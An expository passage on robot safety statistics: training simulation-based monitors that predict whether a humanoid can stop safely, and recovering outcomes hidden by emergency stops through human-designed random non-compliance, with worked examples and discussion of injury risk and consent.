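So far the emergency stop has counted as the safe option, but a humanoid robot in the middle of a step may fall over if it tries to stop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a network to recognise the states from which a stop would succeed. Let the robot's stopping routine begin in state $x$. The network estimates

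$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = P(\text{the robot reaches a stable stand in time, without a fall or collision} \mid x).$$

One way to get the training data is to record ordinary runs, restore moments from them in a simulator and trigger the stopping routine there. A simulator can restart from any state as often as necessary, whereas doing this on hardware would be slow and sometimes wreck the robot.

Most moments of an ordinary run are easy to classify, so sampling them evenly wastes effort. The team's method, PRISM, tests the current network on a fixed set of states, finds the regions where its errors are largest, and samples new runs more densely there:

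$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{nom}}(x) + \beta\,p_{\text{imp}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{nom}}$ is the distribution of states in ordinary runs, $p_{\text{imp}}$ covers only the difficult regions, and $\beta$ sets how heavily sampling favors those regions. Sampling that depends only on the state doesn't bias the estimate for a given state, but estimating the overall share of unsafe states would require importance weights.

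With about 7,300 labelled states, PRISM correctly identified 87.9 percent of unsafe states, compared with 78.3 percent for even sampling with a similar number. With about 12,600 labels, even sampling reached 89.2 percent. PRISM's labels came from 54 runs, while those in the smaller even-sampling test came from only 30, so some of the gain may be due to more varied runs.

This approach depends on the simulator behaving like the real robot. When Sun and colleagues raised the friction of the simulated ground beyond the training range, the network identified 74.7 percent of unsafe states, down from 88.8 percent, because the robot tripped over its own feet when it braked. On five recorded runs of a real humanoid, the network identified 94.1 percent of the unsafe states and 70 percent of the safe ones. But the labels for the real runs also come from simulated stops, so these figures measure agreement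 with the simulator and don't show how often the real robot would have fallen.

The same set-up could supply the outcomes that are missing from a log because of emergency stops. Researchers would restore the state at each stop and let the robot's own policy continue, much as Waymo did with its takeovers.

### Leaving harmless stops to chance

A team can also collect the missing outcomes from the real robot by ignoring some stops at random. Orseau and Armstrong's learner does this to keep exploring. Ignoring stops at random also helps with correcting a dataset, because the team chooses the recording probability and so knows it exactly.

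Suppose the arm now carries plastic mugs above a foam mat, so that a slipping mug either settles and reaches the shelf, for a return of 1, or falls, for a return of −1. The operator presses the button in all 500 of the swings that reach $s_3$. A program obeys 80 percent of the presses and lets the arm continue after the other 100. If 40 of those mugs settle and 60 fall, the average return after a slip is −0.2. Each continuation has a weight of 5, and the swing is worth

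$$V(s_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-0.2) = 0.23,$$

with a standard error of about 0.05. Without the random continuations, the value could have been anywhere between −0.17 and 0.83. Now it is clearly below the 1/2 for the careful path, at the price of 60 dropped plastic mugs.

This works only if the log records every press, whether the program obeyed it, and the probability that it would. The program's random draw also must not depend on what is happening to the mug. If the operator can press a second time when the mug starts to tip, the continuations that remain uninterrupted are again the ones that went well. Lin and colleagues' scheduled windows without automatic help have this weakness, because a person can end them early. People in any real workplace will want such a second button, so the analyst has to count its uses and treat them as missing outcomes.

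Some stops can be left out of the lottery altogether. Suppose somebody stands next to the arm in 50 of the 500 slips, and the program always obeys the button in those cases. The other 450 slips still have an average return of −0.2. If a slip near a person can return anything from −10 to 1, then

$$V(s_1) = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.45\cdot(-0.2) + 0.05\,x, \qquad -0.26 \le V(s_1) \le 0.29.$$

Even the upper end is below 1/2, so the team can choose the careful path without knowing how dangerous the swing is and without risking a slip next to a person.

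Measuring how often slips cause injuries by letting them continue would mean injuring people. If one slip in 100 causes an injury, a team would have to let about 300 slips continue for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. An estimate with a standard error of about a third of the true rate would require around ten injuries. Obeying the button more often would reduce the number of injuries, but it would reduce the amount of information in the same proportion. People who walk past the arm also haven't agreed to take part.

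The team can let the mugs fall on a dummy foot instead and measure the force of the impact. They then need other data to estimate the injury from that force. Similarly, Schwall and colleagues use national crash databases to estimate the severity of a simulated collision from its speed and angle. Each part of such an estimate rests on real measurements, but no one has observed the whole sequence from slip to injury.
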